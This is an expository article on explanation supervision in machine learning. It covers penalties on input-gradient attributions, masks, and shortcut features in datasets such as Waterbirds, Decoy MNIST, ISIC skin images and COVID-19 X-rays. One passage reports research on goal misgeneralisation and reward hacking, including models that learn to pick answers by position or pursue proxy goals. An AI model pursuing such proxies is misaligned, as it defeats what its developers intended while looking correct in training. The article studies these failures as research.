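# Explanation supervision and the shortcuts that humans fail to notice

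## Shortcuts, explanation supervision and the claim at issue

Explanation supervision trains machine-learning models on human judgements about evidence as well as about answers. People mark the parts of a training example that the model should not rely on, and the training procedure penalises the model whenever an explanation of its output points at those parts. The purpose is to remove shortcuts. A shortcut (many papers say "spurious feature") predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it fails when conditions change. A core feature is one that people mean the model to use and that stays predictive when conditions change. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite neural networks that were supposed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific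 to each hospital. The tokens are the shortcut, and the state of the lungs is the core feature.

It is partly true that explanation supervision cannot remove a shortcut nobody has noticed, since nobody can mark what they have not seen. How far this objection holds depends on what counts as noticing a shortcut.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds, a dataset often used in later work on shortcuts. They took a 2011 collection of bird photographs that included a pixel-by-pixel outline of each bird, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds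 are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

Calling the bird the core feature and the background the shortcut is therefore a decision about the task, and it can't be determined from the pictures. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, someone who wanted the model to decide by habitat would have to call the background relevant and the bird's own features spurious.

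A group is the set of examples that share a class label and a value of the shortcut. Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four groups, and a group label records which one an image belongs to. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, the rare groups where the shortcut points to the wrong label. The table gives the size of each group and the accuracy on new images that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for an ordinary neural network.

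| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four counts against the groups in another order, with 3,498 waterbirds on water. That looks like a slip. Sagawa and colleagues state that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land, and Liu and colleagues put that group at 1.2% of the training data and all waterbirds together at 23%, which fits only the order above.)

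Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. Each image counts once, so each group counts in proportion to its size. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%, and misclassifies the other 240. Average accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this rule from a model that recognises birds and errs at random on one image in twenty.

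A real network does better than the crude rule but fails in the same place. Weighted by each group's share of the training set, the four accuracies in the table average 97.3%, the figure Liu and colleagues report. The average falls to 85.4% if each group counts equally. If the network had misclassified every waterbird on land, the weighted average would still have been 96.5%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 72.6% here. Even that is somewhat high, because Liu and colleagues tuned the network for its worst group. But computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test images, so someone must already have thought of the background.

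Training accuracy does not reveal the shortcut either, even when it is measured separately for each group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM until it correctly classified 100% of the training images in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which a network of that size can memorise. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

The networks seem to have been able to identify the birds well enough, but the backgrounds had more influence on their predictions. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a second network, trained on a version of the dataset with no minority images, the same change raised it from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,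 which presumably helped.

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, care about this because a model that has learned a coincidental pattern instead of the intended principle can look correct throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not have distinguished the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such a substitute a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to similar behaviour in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some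 new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin agent as its example of this route to misalignment, but the pattern also occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models whose training questions always had the right answer in position A learned to choose by position. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), broad misalignment can arise in a similar way when all the fine-tuning examples come from one persona, because the model has no way to learn the task apart from the persona, which then appears on unrelated prompts too. Langosco and colleagues think this kind of failure may be worse than plain incompetence, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its competence to reach arbitrarily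 bad states.

### What explanation supervision adds to training

ERM trains a model on images and labels, which don't specify what makes a bird a waterbird. Any rule that produces the right labels satisfies the training objective.

To add something about reasons, one needs a way to find out what a model is using. An attribution is an explanation that scores each part of an input by how much it affects the model's output. For a photograph the parts are pixels, and one can display the scores as a heat map over the picture. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, the paper that founded this line of work, used the input gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. High scores on the bamboo behind a gull are a sign that the bamboo is affecting the answer. (For that image, at least. A gradient describes the model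 only in the neighbourhood of one input.)

Explanation supervision then compares the attribution with a human annotation. The annotation can be an irrelevance mask, which marks the parts of an input that the model should not use, or a relevance mask, which marks the parts it should use. Training adds a term to the loss that grows with the attribution inside an irrelevance mask or outside a relevance mask. A model that relies on the bamboo can have as low an ordinary loss as one that relies on the gull, so ERM does not favour either. If an annotator has marked the bamboo as irrelevant, the extra term penalises only the model that relies on the bamboo.

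Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then constraining the explanations should constrain what it does. This argument depends heavily on the explanations being faithful. Even if they are, the penalty acts only where somebody has marked something, so the extra term has no effect when the mask is blank.

### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that annotators must know the shortcut beforehand. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* comes close to this, stating that mitigation "first requires an awareness of their presence". Liu and colleagues' method uses no masks, only a small set of group labels for tuning, but they similarly concede that practitioners must still be aware of the spurious correlation to define the groups.

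The strong form seems true when annotators fill in irrelevance masks by marking whatever they distrust. If none of them distrusts the forest, it stays unmarked and the penalty never applies to it.

The claim is false as a general statement, and Waterbirds can be used to construct a counterexample. The outlines in the 2011 collection existed before Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation between bird and background, so the people who drew them cannot have known of the shortcut. They did know where the bird was, and anyone can turn their outlines into relevance masks, so that the penalty covers everything outside the bird, including forest and ocean. How well such a penalty works is a separate question.

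The weak form of the claim allows for this, since it says that a shortcut survives if no human judgement, direct or indirect, bears on it. A mask over the forest is a direct judgement, while an outline around the bird or a choice among finished models is an indirect one. For people who have no masks, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models, each penalised for using whatever the previous one used most, and letting a domain expert choose among them. The expert doesn't need to suspect a shortcut in advance, which counts against the strong form of the claim, but still has to recognise the right model.

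The weak form of the claim would be impossible to refute if "indirect" covered any human contact with the data, since somebody chose the labels. For the claim to be worth testing, the human judgement has to favour the core feature over the shortcut. Most labels in Waterbirds don't, because the bird and the background agree on 95% of the training images. The other 240 images are a less clear case because their labels match the bird and contradict the background. The data therefore contains some information against the shortcut, even if nobody looked at those images with backgrounds in mind.

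"Survives" also needs qualifying, because a general-purpose penalty, which uses no information about birds or forests, might weaken a shortcut by luck. But *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) proves that an L1 penalty, which pushes a model towards using few features, can sometimes amplify a shortcut. The risk is greatest when the shortcut correlates with relevant concepts that nobody has identified, since the penalty cannot distinguish the shortcut from those concepts. The weak form is therefore best read as the claim that people cannot rely on a shortcut going away without a judgement that bears on it.

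### Knowing, pointing and labelling

Saying that a person "noticed" a shortcut can mean that they know it exists, that they can point to it in an input, or that they can label which examples contain it. Ross and colleagues already distinguished the first two when they wrote that people sometimes "do not know the right explanation or cannot easily encode it".

The shortcut in Waterbirds is easy to notice, point to and label, which matters when judging a method that does well on the dataset. The background is obvious once somebody mentions it, it fills a definite region, and a person can sort an image at a glance. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict hair colour and the shortcut was gender: blond men make up only 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Each photograph comes with a gender attribute, so labelling takes no further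 work. Pointing to the shortcut is harder because no patch of pixels holds gender and nothing else, and the hair, which the model is supposed to look at, is presumably part of what gives gender away. Their third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions there tend to contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Once a person knows this, they can use a word search to both point to the shortcut and label the examples.

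Even with explanations to hand, people can find it hard to discover a shortcut they do not already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on planted artefacts and tested whether three types of explanation, including attributions, would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that do not stand out, such as a blurred background. Attributions also raised false alarms, indicating that models depended on an artefact when they did not. An annotator who relies on heat maps to find the shortcuts to mask may well miss them.

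A person can also have one of the three abilities without the others. Someone who could never mark gender on a photograph can still use group DRO, a training method that needs a group label for every training example but no mask. A person can outline a bird without ever having thought about backgrounds.

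## How an explanation penalty works and where the annotator's knowledge enters

In the 2017 method of Ross and colleagues, the irrelevance mask A is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each training example and a column for each input dimension (for a photograph, each pixel). A 1 means the dimension is irrelevant for that example. The table appears in only one of the three terms that training minimises.

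### The loss, term by term

Training looks for the parameters θ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{decay}}$$

The three parts are

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}$$

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} (A_{nd}\,g_{nd})^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}$$

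$$L_{\text{decay}} = \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The model gives class k the probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ on example n. Since $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, the inner sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at that probability. An example adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives the correct class 90%, and 2.30 if the model gives it 10%.

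The second term contains the explanation as the derivative $g_{nd}$, the input gradient for pixel d of example n. Training multiplies this gradient by the mask entry, squares the product and adds up the results. Ross and colleagues used log-probabilities instead of plain probabilities because log-probabilities worked best in practice. They also considered requiring large gradients on relevant pixels. But a relevant pixel should often have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Nobody knows beforehand how large the gradient should be, either.

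The third term, weight decay, penalises all large parameters, regardless of the mask. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties and were 1,000 and 0.0001 in most of the 2017 experiments.

The effect of the mask is easiest to follow in a logistic regression, a model with one weight $w_d$ per feature and two classes, to which it gives probabilities $p_n$ and $1-p_n$. Here the derivative is

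$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\left[\log p_n + \log(1-p_n)\right] = (1-2p_n)\,w_d$$

so feature d of example n adds $\lambda_1 A_{nd}(1-2p_n)^2 w_d^2$ to the loss. If an annotator has marked the feature, training can lower this amount by shrinking $w_d$. If nobody has marked it, $A_{nd}$ is 0 and the amount is 0, however large the weight. The model could base its whole decision on an unmarked feature without any penalty from the second term. A mask consisting entirely of ones is as uninformative as a blank one. It penalises all gradients alike, which can help a model generalise, but it doesn't favour the gull over the bamboo.

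The penalty can still affect an unmarked feature indirectly. The factor $(1-2p_n)^2$ shrinks as $p_n$ approaches one half, so a model can also reduce the penalty by becoming less sure of its answers. Similarly, for neural networks, Heo, Piratla and colleagues observed in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) that the penalty tends to smooth the whole model, because reducing the gradients everywhere also reduces them inside the mask. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla found in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) that a network trained on skin images with the 2017 penalty had become insensitive to both marked and unmarked regions, and they concluded that it learned poorly from both. This may weaken an unnoticed shortcut, but it also weakens the core feature.

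Even a feature marked as irrelevant can keep some influence, because the penalty applies only at the training examples. Heo and colleagues show this with points on a plane, where the model should use the horizontal coordinate and ignore the vertical one. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary ran almost vertically past every training point but curved in the gaps between them, so moving a new point up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also prove that for Gaussian processes, a flexible family of functions, changing the irrelevant feature still changes the output even if the gradient is exactly zero at every training point, unless the function is very smooth.

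Ghitu and colleagues penalise the largest gradient among copies of each image in which only the masked pixels are slightly altered. This makes the penalty harder to satisfy by accident. They leave everything outside the mask unpenalised so that the model can learn from it, which means the model can also learn an unnoticed shortcut there.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues trained a small network on it, which reached 98% accuracy on the training images and 96% on new ones. They then made Decoy MNIST by adding a grey square, four pixels by four, to a random corner of every image. In the training images the shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 came with a white square (255) and a 9 with a dark one (30). In the test images the shade was random.

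Without masks, the network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When A had ones at exactly the pixels covered by the squares, test accuracy returned to about the 96% baseline. The squares take up only 16 of the 784 pixels.

For their second dataset, Iris-Cancer, the researchers joined two unrelated tables. Each of the 100 rows held four measurements of an iris flower and thirty of a breast tumour, and either set could predict the label. Over 350 random splits, the network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test rows. When the researchers masked those four columns during training, test accuracy was almost the same with and without the flower measurements.

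Ross and colleagues state that they "deliberately constructed" both datasets. They wrote the rule for the grey squares and joined the flowers to the tumours, so they knew where to put the ones. Their results are good evidence that a penalty can suppress a shortcut once somebody has found it, but they do not show whether an annotator would have found it unaided.

A third experiment, Toy Color, shows how much marking the method needs. The images were five pixels by five, in four colours. In one class, the four corners always shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Images in the other class met neither condition. Either rule classifies every image correctly, so neither is a shortcut that would fail later. Without any marking, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners on about a thousand images, or 5%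 of the dataset, it switched to the top-row rule. Fifty images, or 0.2%, were enough if every minibatch (the handful of examples that training processes at each step) included some of the marked ones. At intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

Annotators can therefore leave most examples unmarked, provided that the same shortcut recurs in the ones they mark. The fifty masks changed how the network treated thousands of unmasked images because all of those images had corners. Masking the corners would not directly address a different shortcut, no matter how many corner masks were added.

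Taking away the easier rule by masking the corners lowered accuracy when there were few training examples, and this disadvantage disappeared only as the dataset grew. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn because its three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only 4.

Later groups have mostly reproduced the Decoy MNIST result. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2017 penalty raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods and reports a rise from 78.9% to 98.8% for this one, the same accuracy their network reached on images without squares. In the 2025 experiments of Ghitu and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the 2017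 penalty and 94.7% with the best of their own variants.

In a harder version, Heo and colleagues filled half of each image with a decoy that revealed the label, and swapped the halves at random. Their masks covered the decoy completely, but the 2017 penalty raised worst-group accuracy only from 10.5% to 46.2%. Worst-group accuracy reached 95.8% when they also trained the network to keep its answer even if the masked pixels changed. Both methods required knowledge of the shortcut, but that knowledge was not enough for the penalty alone.

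Friedrich and colleagues also checked whether the penalty had changed the model or only the explanation that it penalises. On Decoy MNIST, they scored how far three kinds of explanation pointed at the grey square. The score for input gradients, which the penalty acts on, fell from 23.1% to zero. The score for LIME, which hides parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. Test accuracy had returned to its clean level, so the LIME score may exaggerate the square's remaining influence. The zero for input gradients is not independent evidence that the penalty worked, because training aimed directly at it.

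Ghitu and colleagues deliberately degraded their masks to test how much the quality of the marking matters. Shrinking the masks had little effect on their method. Enlarging them did the most harm, because a mask that extends onto the core feature also penalises the model for using that feature. Moving the masks away from the shortcut lowered accuracy too. They recommend making masks accurate before making more of them.

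### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Human knowledge enters most obviously through the mask, but someone also has to choose λ₁. The usual procedure is to try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data (examples held back from training). Ross and colleagues warn against this when the validation data contain the same confound as the training data. On Decoy MNIST, choosing λ₁ with a validation set that includes the informative squares would probably lead to a weak penalty, because the network that relied on the squares had higher training accuracy (99.6%) than the network trained without them (98%).

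They recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size, which requires no such data. In their tests, this balance also gave the highest accuracy on the unconfounded test images, and missing it by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ₁, the network did no better than guessing because the cross-entropy had become negligible in the loss.

Other researchers have used knowledge of the shortcut at this stage too. For their version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues chose settings using validation images in which the decoy indicated a wrong digit. Making such images requires knowing what the decoy is. This doesn't undermine their comparison between methods, since all the methods had the same help, but it means that the accuracy figures show what is possible for someone who can already build a test for the shortcut.

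When Ghitu and colleagues kept weight decay at its best setting and reduced the share of training images with masks, the methods that used weight decay lost hardly any worst-group accuracy. They suspect that in many earlier experiments weight decay was either the main cause of the improvement or at least indispensable to it. Weight decay is a general-purpose penalty, but using it to remove a shortcut may still depend on someone knowing about the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy dropped quickly as weight decay moved away from its best setting, and finding that setting presumably takes images on which the shortcut fails. The masks' contribution is clearer in one of their own variants, trained without weight decay. Its accuracy stayed high as they removed masks and collapsed when none were left.

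### Coloured patches in skin images

Rieger and colleagues studied a shortcut that occurred naturally in photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The task was to separate 19,372 benign lesions from 2,282 malignant ones. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, like a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant images do. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign.

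The researchers knew about the patches before training, so they wrote a rule to find them instead of marking thousands of images by hand. A program divided each image into segments, measured the average colour of each, and marked those that differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. It could find only what the rule described. The trained network gave less weight to patches whose colour was far from that skin tone. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the network can identify such patches more easily, though the program may also have failed to mark some of the paler patches.

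Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), replaces the input gradient with a different attribution. It splits the network's output into the part from a chosen group of pixels and the part from everything else, and penalises the first part. They tested it on images without patches and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

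| Training | AUC on images without patches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, after deleting all images with patches | 0.88 |
| CDEP | 0.89 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.75 |

The gain from CDEP is small, and deleting the patched images achieved half of it, though deletion requires the same knowledge and no explanations. The 2017 penalty did poorly, but the comparison is not quite fair because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try fewer settings.

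Other studies of ISIC images also found weaker results than studies with planted shortcuts. Friedrich and colleagues found that none of their six methods improved overall accuracy, although the explanations pointed at the patches less. Heo and colleagues report the effect of the 2017 penalty separately for each group. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.1% on benign lesions without a patch, but fell from 79.6% to 63.2% on malignant lesions. Part of the original 79.6% presumably came from the shortcut, since a network that uses the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer will catch many cancers. The penalty removed that shortcut without replacing it with a better cue, and in a clinic the lower accuracy would mean more missed cancers. The methods had improved by 2025. Ghitu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 51.7% for ordinary training, 63.0% for the 2017 penalty and 78.2% for one of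 their variants, which also had the highest average accuracy.

Knowing about a shortcut isn't always enough to write a mask for it. Rieger and colleagues also coloured the MNIST digits, one colour per digit, and swapped the colours in the test images. Anyone can see this shortcut, but the same pixels carry both colour and shape. The 2017 penalty left accuracy at 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalising what single pixels contributed on their own, since a single pixel can show colour but not shape. The annotator therefore had to specify how colour differs from shape. In text, knowing the shortcut can be enough, because a list of words can serve as the mask. Ghitu and colleagues added "spielberg" to the start of every positive film review in a training set and "jonah" to the start of every negative one. On test reviews where either word could appear regardless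 of the verdict, penalising a list of suspect words raised worst-group accuracy from 0.1% to 64.7% with the 2017 method and to 83.0% with one of their own.

In all these cases the practitioner decides which evidence counts as wrong, and Rieger and colleagues point out that a wrong or biased explanation will produce a wrong or biased model. An incomplete explanation is a subtler problem. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) recorded seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images: patches, dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers and ink. None correlated strongly with the diagnosis on its own. Yet in an earlier experiment that they cite, networks trained and tested on images with at least 70% blacked out, including the lesion, still reached an AUC of 0.71. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the remaining background with an average one,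 the AUC fell to 0.60. Something around the lesion was informative, and they think features that are hard to find are a more likely cause than the seven artefacts adding up to the whole effect. A mask over the patches would leave all of this information available to the model.

### A noticed shortcut beside an unnoticed one

Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely more on some shortcuts when training suppresses others, and they cite experiments on images with several shortcuts. They regard this as a problem for whoever identifies the shortcuts and makes the masks. A small calculation shows how serious it can be.

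Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and that a model has three features to predict it from. Each feature equals the label plus its own independent Gaussian noise. The variance of the noise is 1 for the core feature, 0.25 for a shortcut that the annotator has noticed and 0.5 for a shortcut that nobody has noticed, so both shortcuts are more reliable than the core feature in training. The log-odds in favour of +1 are

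$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)} = \sum_i \frac{2x_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

and the best possible model gives each feature a weight in proportion to $1/\sigma_i^2$. The weights for the core feature, the noticed shortcut and the unnoticed shortcut are therefore in the ratio 1:4:2, and the unnoticed shortcut has 2/7, or 29%, of the total. If a perfect penalty now sets the noticed shortcut's weight to zero, the other two remain at 1:2, and the unnoticed shortcut has 67%.

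What this does to accuracy depends on the conditions after training. Suppose that a shortcut can reverse, so that it equals minus the label plus the same noise as before. The accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i s_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2}}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is −1 for a reversed feature and +1 otherwise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If only the unnoticed shortcut reverses, for instance, the full model has (1 + 4 − 2)/√7 = 1.13 inside the brackets, which gives 87%. After the removal it is (1 − 2)/√3 = −0.58, which gives 28%.

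| After training | All three features | Noticed shortcut removed | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut reverses | 99.6% | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Only the noticed one reverses | 35.3% | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Only the unnoticed one reverses | 87.2% | 28.2% | 84.1% |
| Both reverse | 2.9% | 28.2% | 84.1% |

The penalty works as the annotator intended in the second row, where the shortcut they distrusted fails and the model no longer depends on it. In the third row, the same penalty turns a fairly good model into one that is worse than chance, because the noticed shortcut was still reliable there and had been outweighing the unnoticed one. If both shortcuts reverse, removing one helps, but 28% is still far below what the core feature achieves alone.

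Removing the noticed shortcut leaves the coefficient of the unnoticed one in the log-odds unchanged, because the noise in each feature is independent. The unnoticed shortcut's share grows because the total shrinks. In a real network, where features overlap and training can reshape them, the coefficient itself could also rise.

The annotator would not discover the second shortcut through ordinary testing. Under the training conditions the corrected model scores 95.8%, slightly less than before, as one would expect after removing a useful but illegitimate clue. To get the stable 84.1% in the last column, someone would have to mark the second shortcut too, or mark the core feature and penalise everything outside it.

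The size of the damage depends on assuming a complete reversal. Shortcuts often just stop being informative, as the grey squares did in the Decoy MNIST test images. If the unnoticed shortcut agrees with the label only half the time and the noticed one stays reliable, accuracy is 93% with all three features and 62% after removing the noticed shortcut. If both shortcuts become uninformative, independently of each other, removing the noticed one raises accuracy slightly, from 56% to 62%. Whether the removal helps therefore depends on which shortcuts will fail, and the annotator has no information about the one that nobody has noticed.

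## Marking the right evidence instead of the wrong evidence

The best objection to the strong claim that explanation supervision can only correct shortcuts people have noticed comes from outlines like those of the birds in Waterbirds, which rule out every background without anyone having to name one. An annotator needs a list of suspected shortcuts to fill in an irrelevance mask, but can fill in a relevance mask by knowing the task, which people usually do before they collect any data.

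### From an outline to a penalty

Suppose that R is a table with a 1 for every pixel the model should use and a 0 for every other pixel. Setting A = 1 − R gives a mask that fits the 2017 penalty, and the second term of the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} \big((1-R_{nd})\,g_{nd}\big)^2$$

The rest of the loss stays the same. The new term penalizes the model for using evidence outside the bird's outline but doesn't reward it for using evidence inside. The model can therefore reduce the cross-entropy with the least penalty by relying on evidence inside the outline.

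Ross and colleagues tried masks of this kind on Toy Color, where the corners and the middle of the top row each reveal the class. When they penalised reliance on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples. Without masks it needed almost 10,000. Neither cue is a shortcut, so this shows only that relevance masks reduce the amount of training data needed.

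Two of the other masks both leave the network with only the top-row rule. Penalising the four corners lowered accuracy on small training sets, but penalising everything except the three top-row pixels raised it consistently. The only difference is that the second mask also penalises the 18 pixels that carry no information about the class. An annotator looking for suspicious evidence would have no reason to mark those pixels, but a network trained on few examples can presumably fit coincidences in them.

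### Cheap sources of relevance masks

Outlining every object by hand is slow. Drawing a box is quicker, but a box around a gull also contains some bamboo, and the model isn't penalized for relying on that bamboo. Eye-trackers can record where annotators look while they work, but *Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) points out that they are expensive and intrusive. Researchers have often used mouse movements instead.

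Han and colleagues looked for marks that annotators already leave while labelling. ImageNet annotators select pictures of a given class from a grid by clicking somewhere on each one. The researchers repeated this work for the 1.28 million training images and saved the click positions. On the images that already had a box around the object, 82.9% of the clicks fell inside it. For COCO, another image collection, annotators drag an icon onto each kind of object they see, and 92.3% of the icons landed on the right object. One pass over ImageNet cost $24,000, but saving the clicks during the original labelling would have cost almost nothing. The annotators were only asked to find a class, such as border collies, so they didn't need to know about any shortcut in the background.

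A click gives a point but no outline, so Han and colleagues trained networks to predict the click's position along with the class, instead of penalising explanations. The gains were modest. For ResNet-50, a common image network, the gap in accuracy between objects on matching backgrounds and objects on random ones shrank from 6.3 to 5.6 points. But it also shrank to 5.9 when the researchers replaced the clicks with random points, so more than half of the improvement came from giving the network a second task. On a test that varies where the object appears in the picture, the clicks raised accuracy from 31.9% to 33.5%, while random points lowered it slightly.

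### What remains inside the lungs

Chest X-rays are a harder test of relevance masks because unwanted evidence can lie both inside and outside the region that matters. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most researchers took all their COVID-19 images from one public repository and their other images from elsewhere. A network could then appear to diagnose the disease by recognising where an image came from.

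In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) checked this by covering the lungs. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a 300-pixel square in the centre, and trained AlexNet, an older image network, to identify which collection the image came from. It distinguished images in the COVID-19 repository from those in three other collections with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99. Evening out the contrast and trimming the edges made little difference, even though one collection had visibly stronger contrast than the others.

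They then trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, still with the lungs covered, and tested it on a collection left out of training. The AUC was now between 0.36 and 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. The network had learned to recognise particular collections, which helped little with a new one.

A relevance mask over the lungs should prevent a model from using this border evidence, whatever it consists of. In *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2020) deleted everything outside the lungs. Deletion is stricter than a penalty, so any information still available to a model after deletion would also be available under a perfectly effective relevance mask. A segmentation network trained on about 1,500 X-rays with existing masks outlined the lungs, and the researchers corrected its failures by hand.

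They used 2,678 images from eight sources and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Task | Whole image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Identify COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Name the source (average over the two largest) | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Recognise the largest source | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Removing the surroundings made the source harder to recognise but far from impossible. The networks had trained on images with randomly altered brightness and contrast, so simple differences in exposure are a less likely explanation. Some of the remaining success may come from detecting COVID-19, since most images in the COVID-19 repository show the disease and none in the largest source do. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the disease from that of the source. In a fairer test, with COVID-19 images from sources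 absent from training, their best lung-only network still reached an F1 of 0.74, so it had probably learned something about the disease too.

The heat maps revealed little about the shortcuts that remained. When the network was given whole images, they often highlighted the upper corners, where many X-rays carry printed text. One example is "AP Portable", which marks images from the portable machines that staff use for patients too ill to stand. When the images were reduced to the lungs, nearly all the heat maps showed the shape of the lungs. A doctor checking them would see that the network was using the right organ but could not tell whether it was responding to an infection or to a hospital's equipment.

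Whoever draws the outline must also decide where legitimate evidence ends. Some of the lung masks that Teixeira and colleagues collected included the area where the lung overlaps the heart, but their segmentation network left it out. If doctors can see signs of disease there, a mask that excludes the area will penalise a model for using legitimate evidence.

### The right object with the wrong property

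An outline can't separate a shortcut from a core feature that shares its pixels, as with the coloured digits above. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a network on similar digits. When it mistook a zero in the nines' colour for a nine, the heat map correctly highlighted the zero, so an annotator could not have objected to the highlighted location.

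CLEVR-Hans3 is a dataset for studying this in richer images, which are computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. An image belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images, but its colour is random in the test images. The second class requires a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training. The third class has no shortcut.

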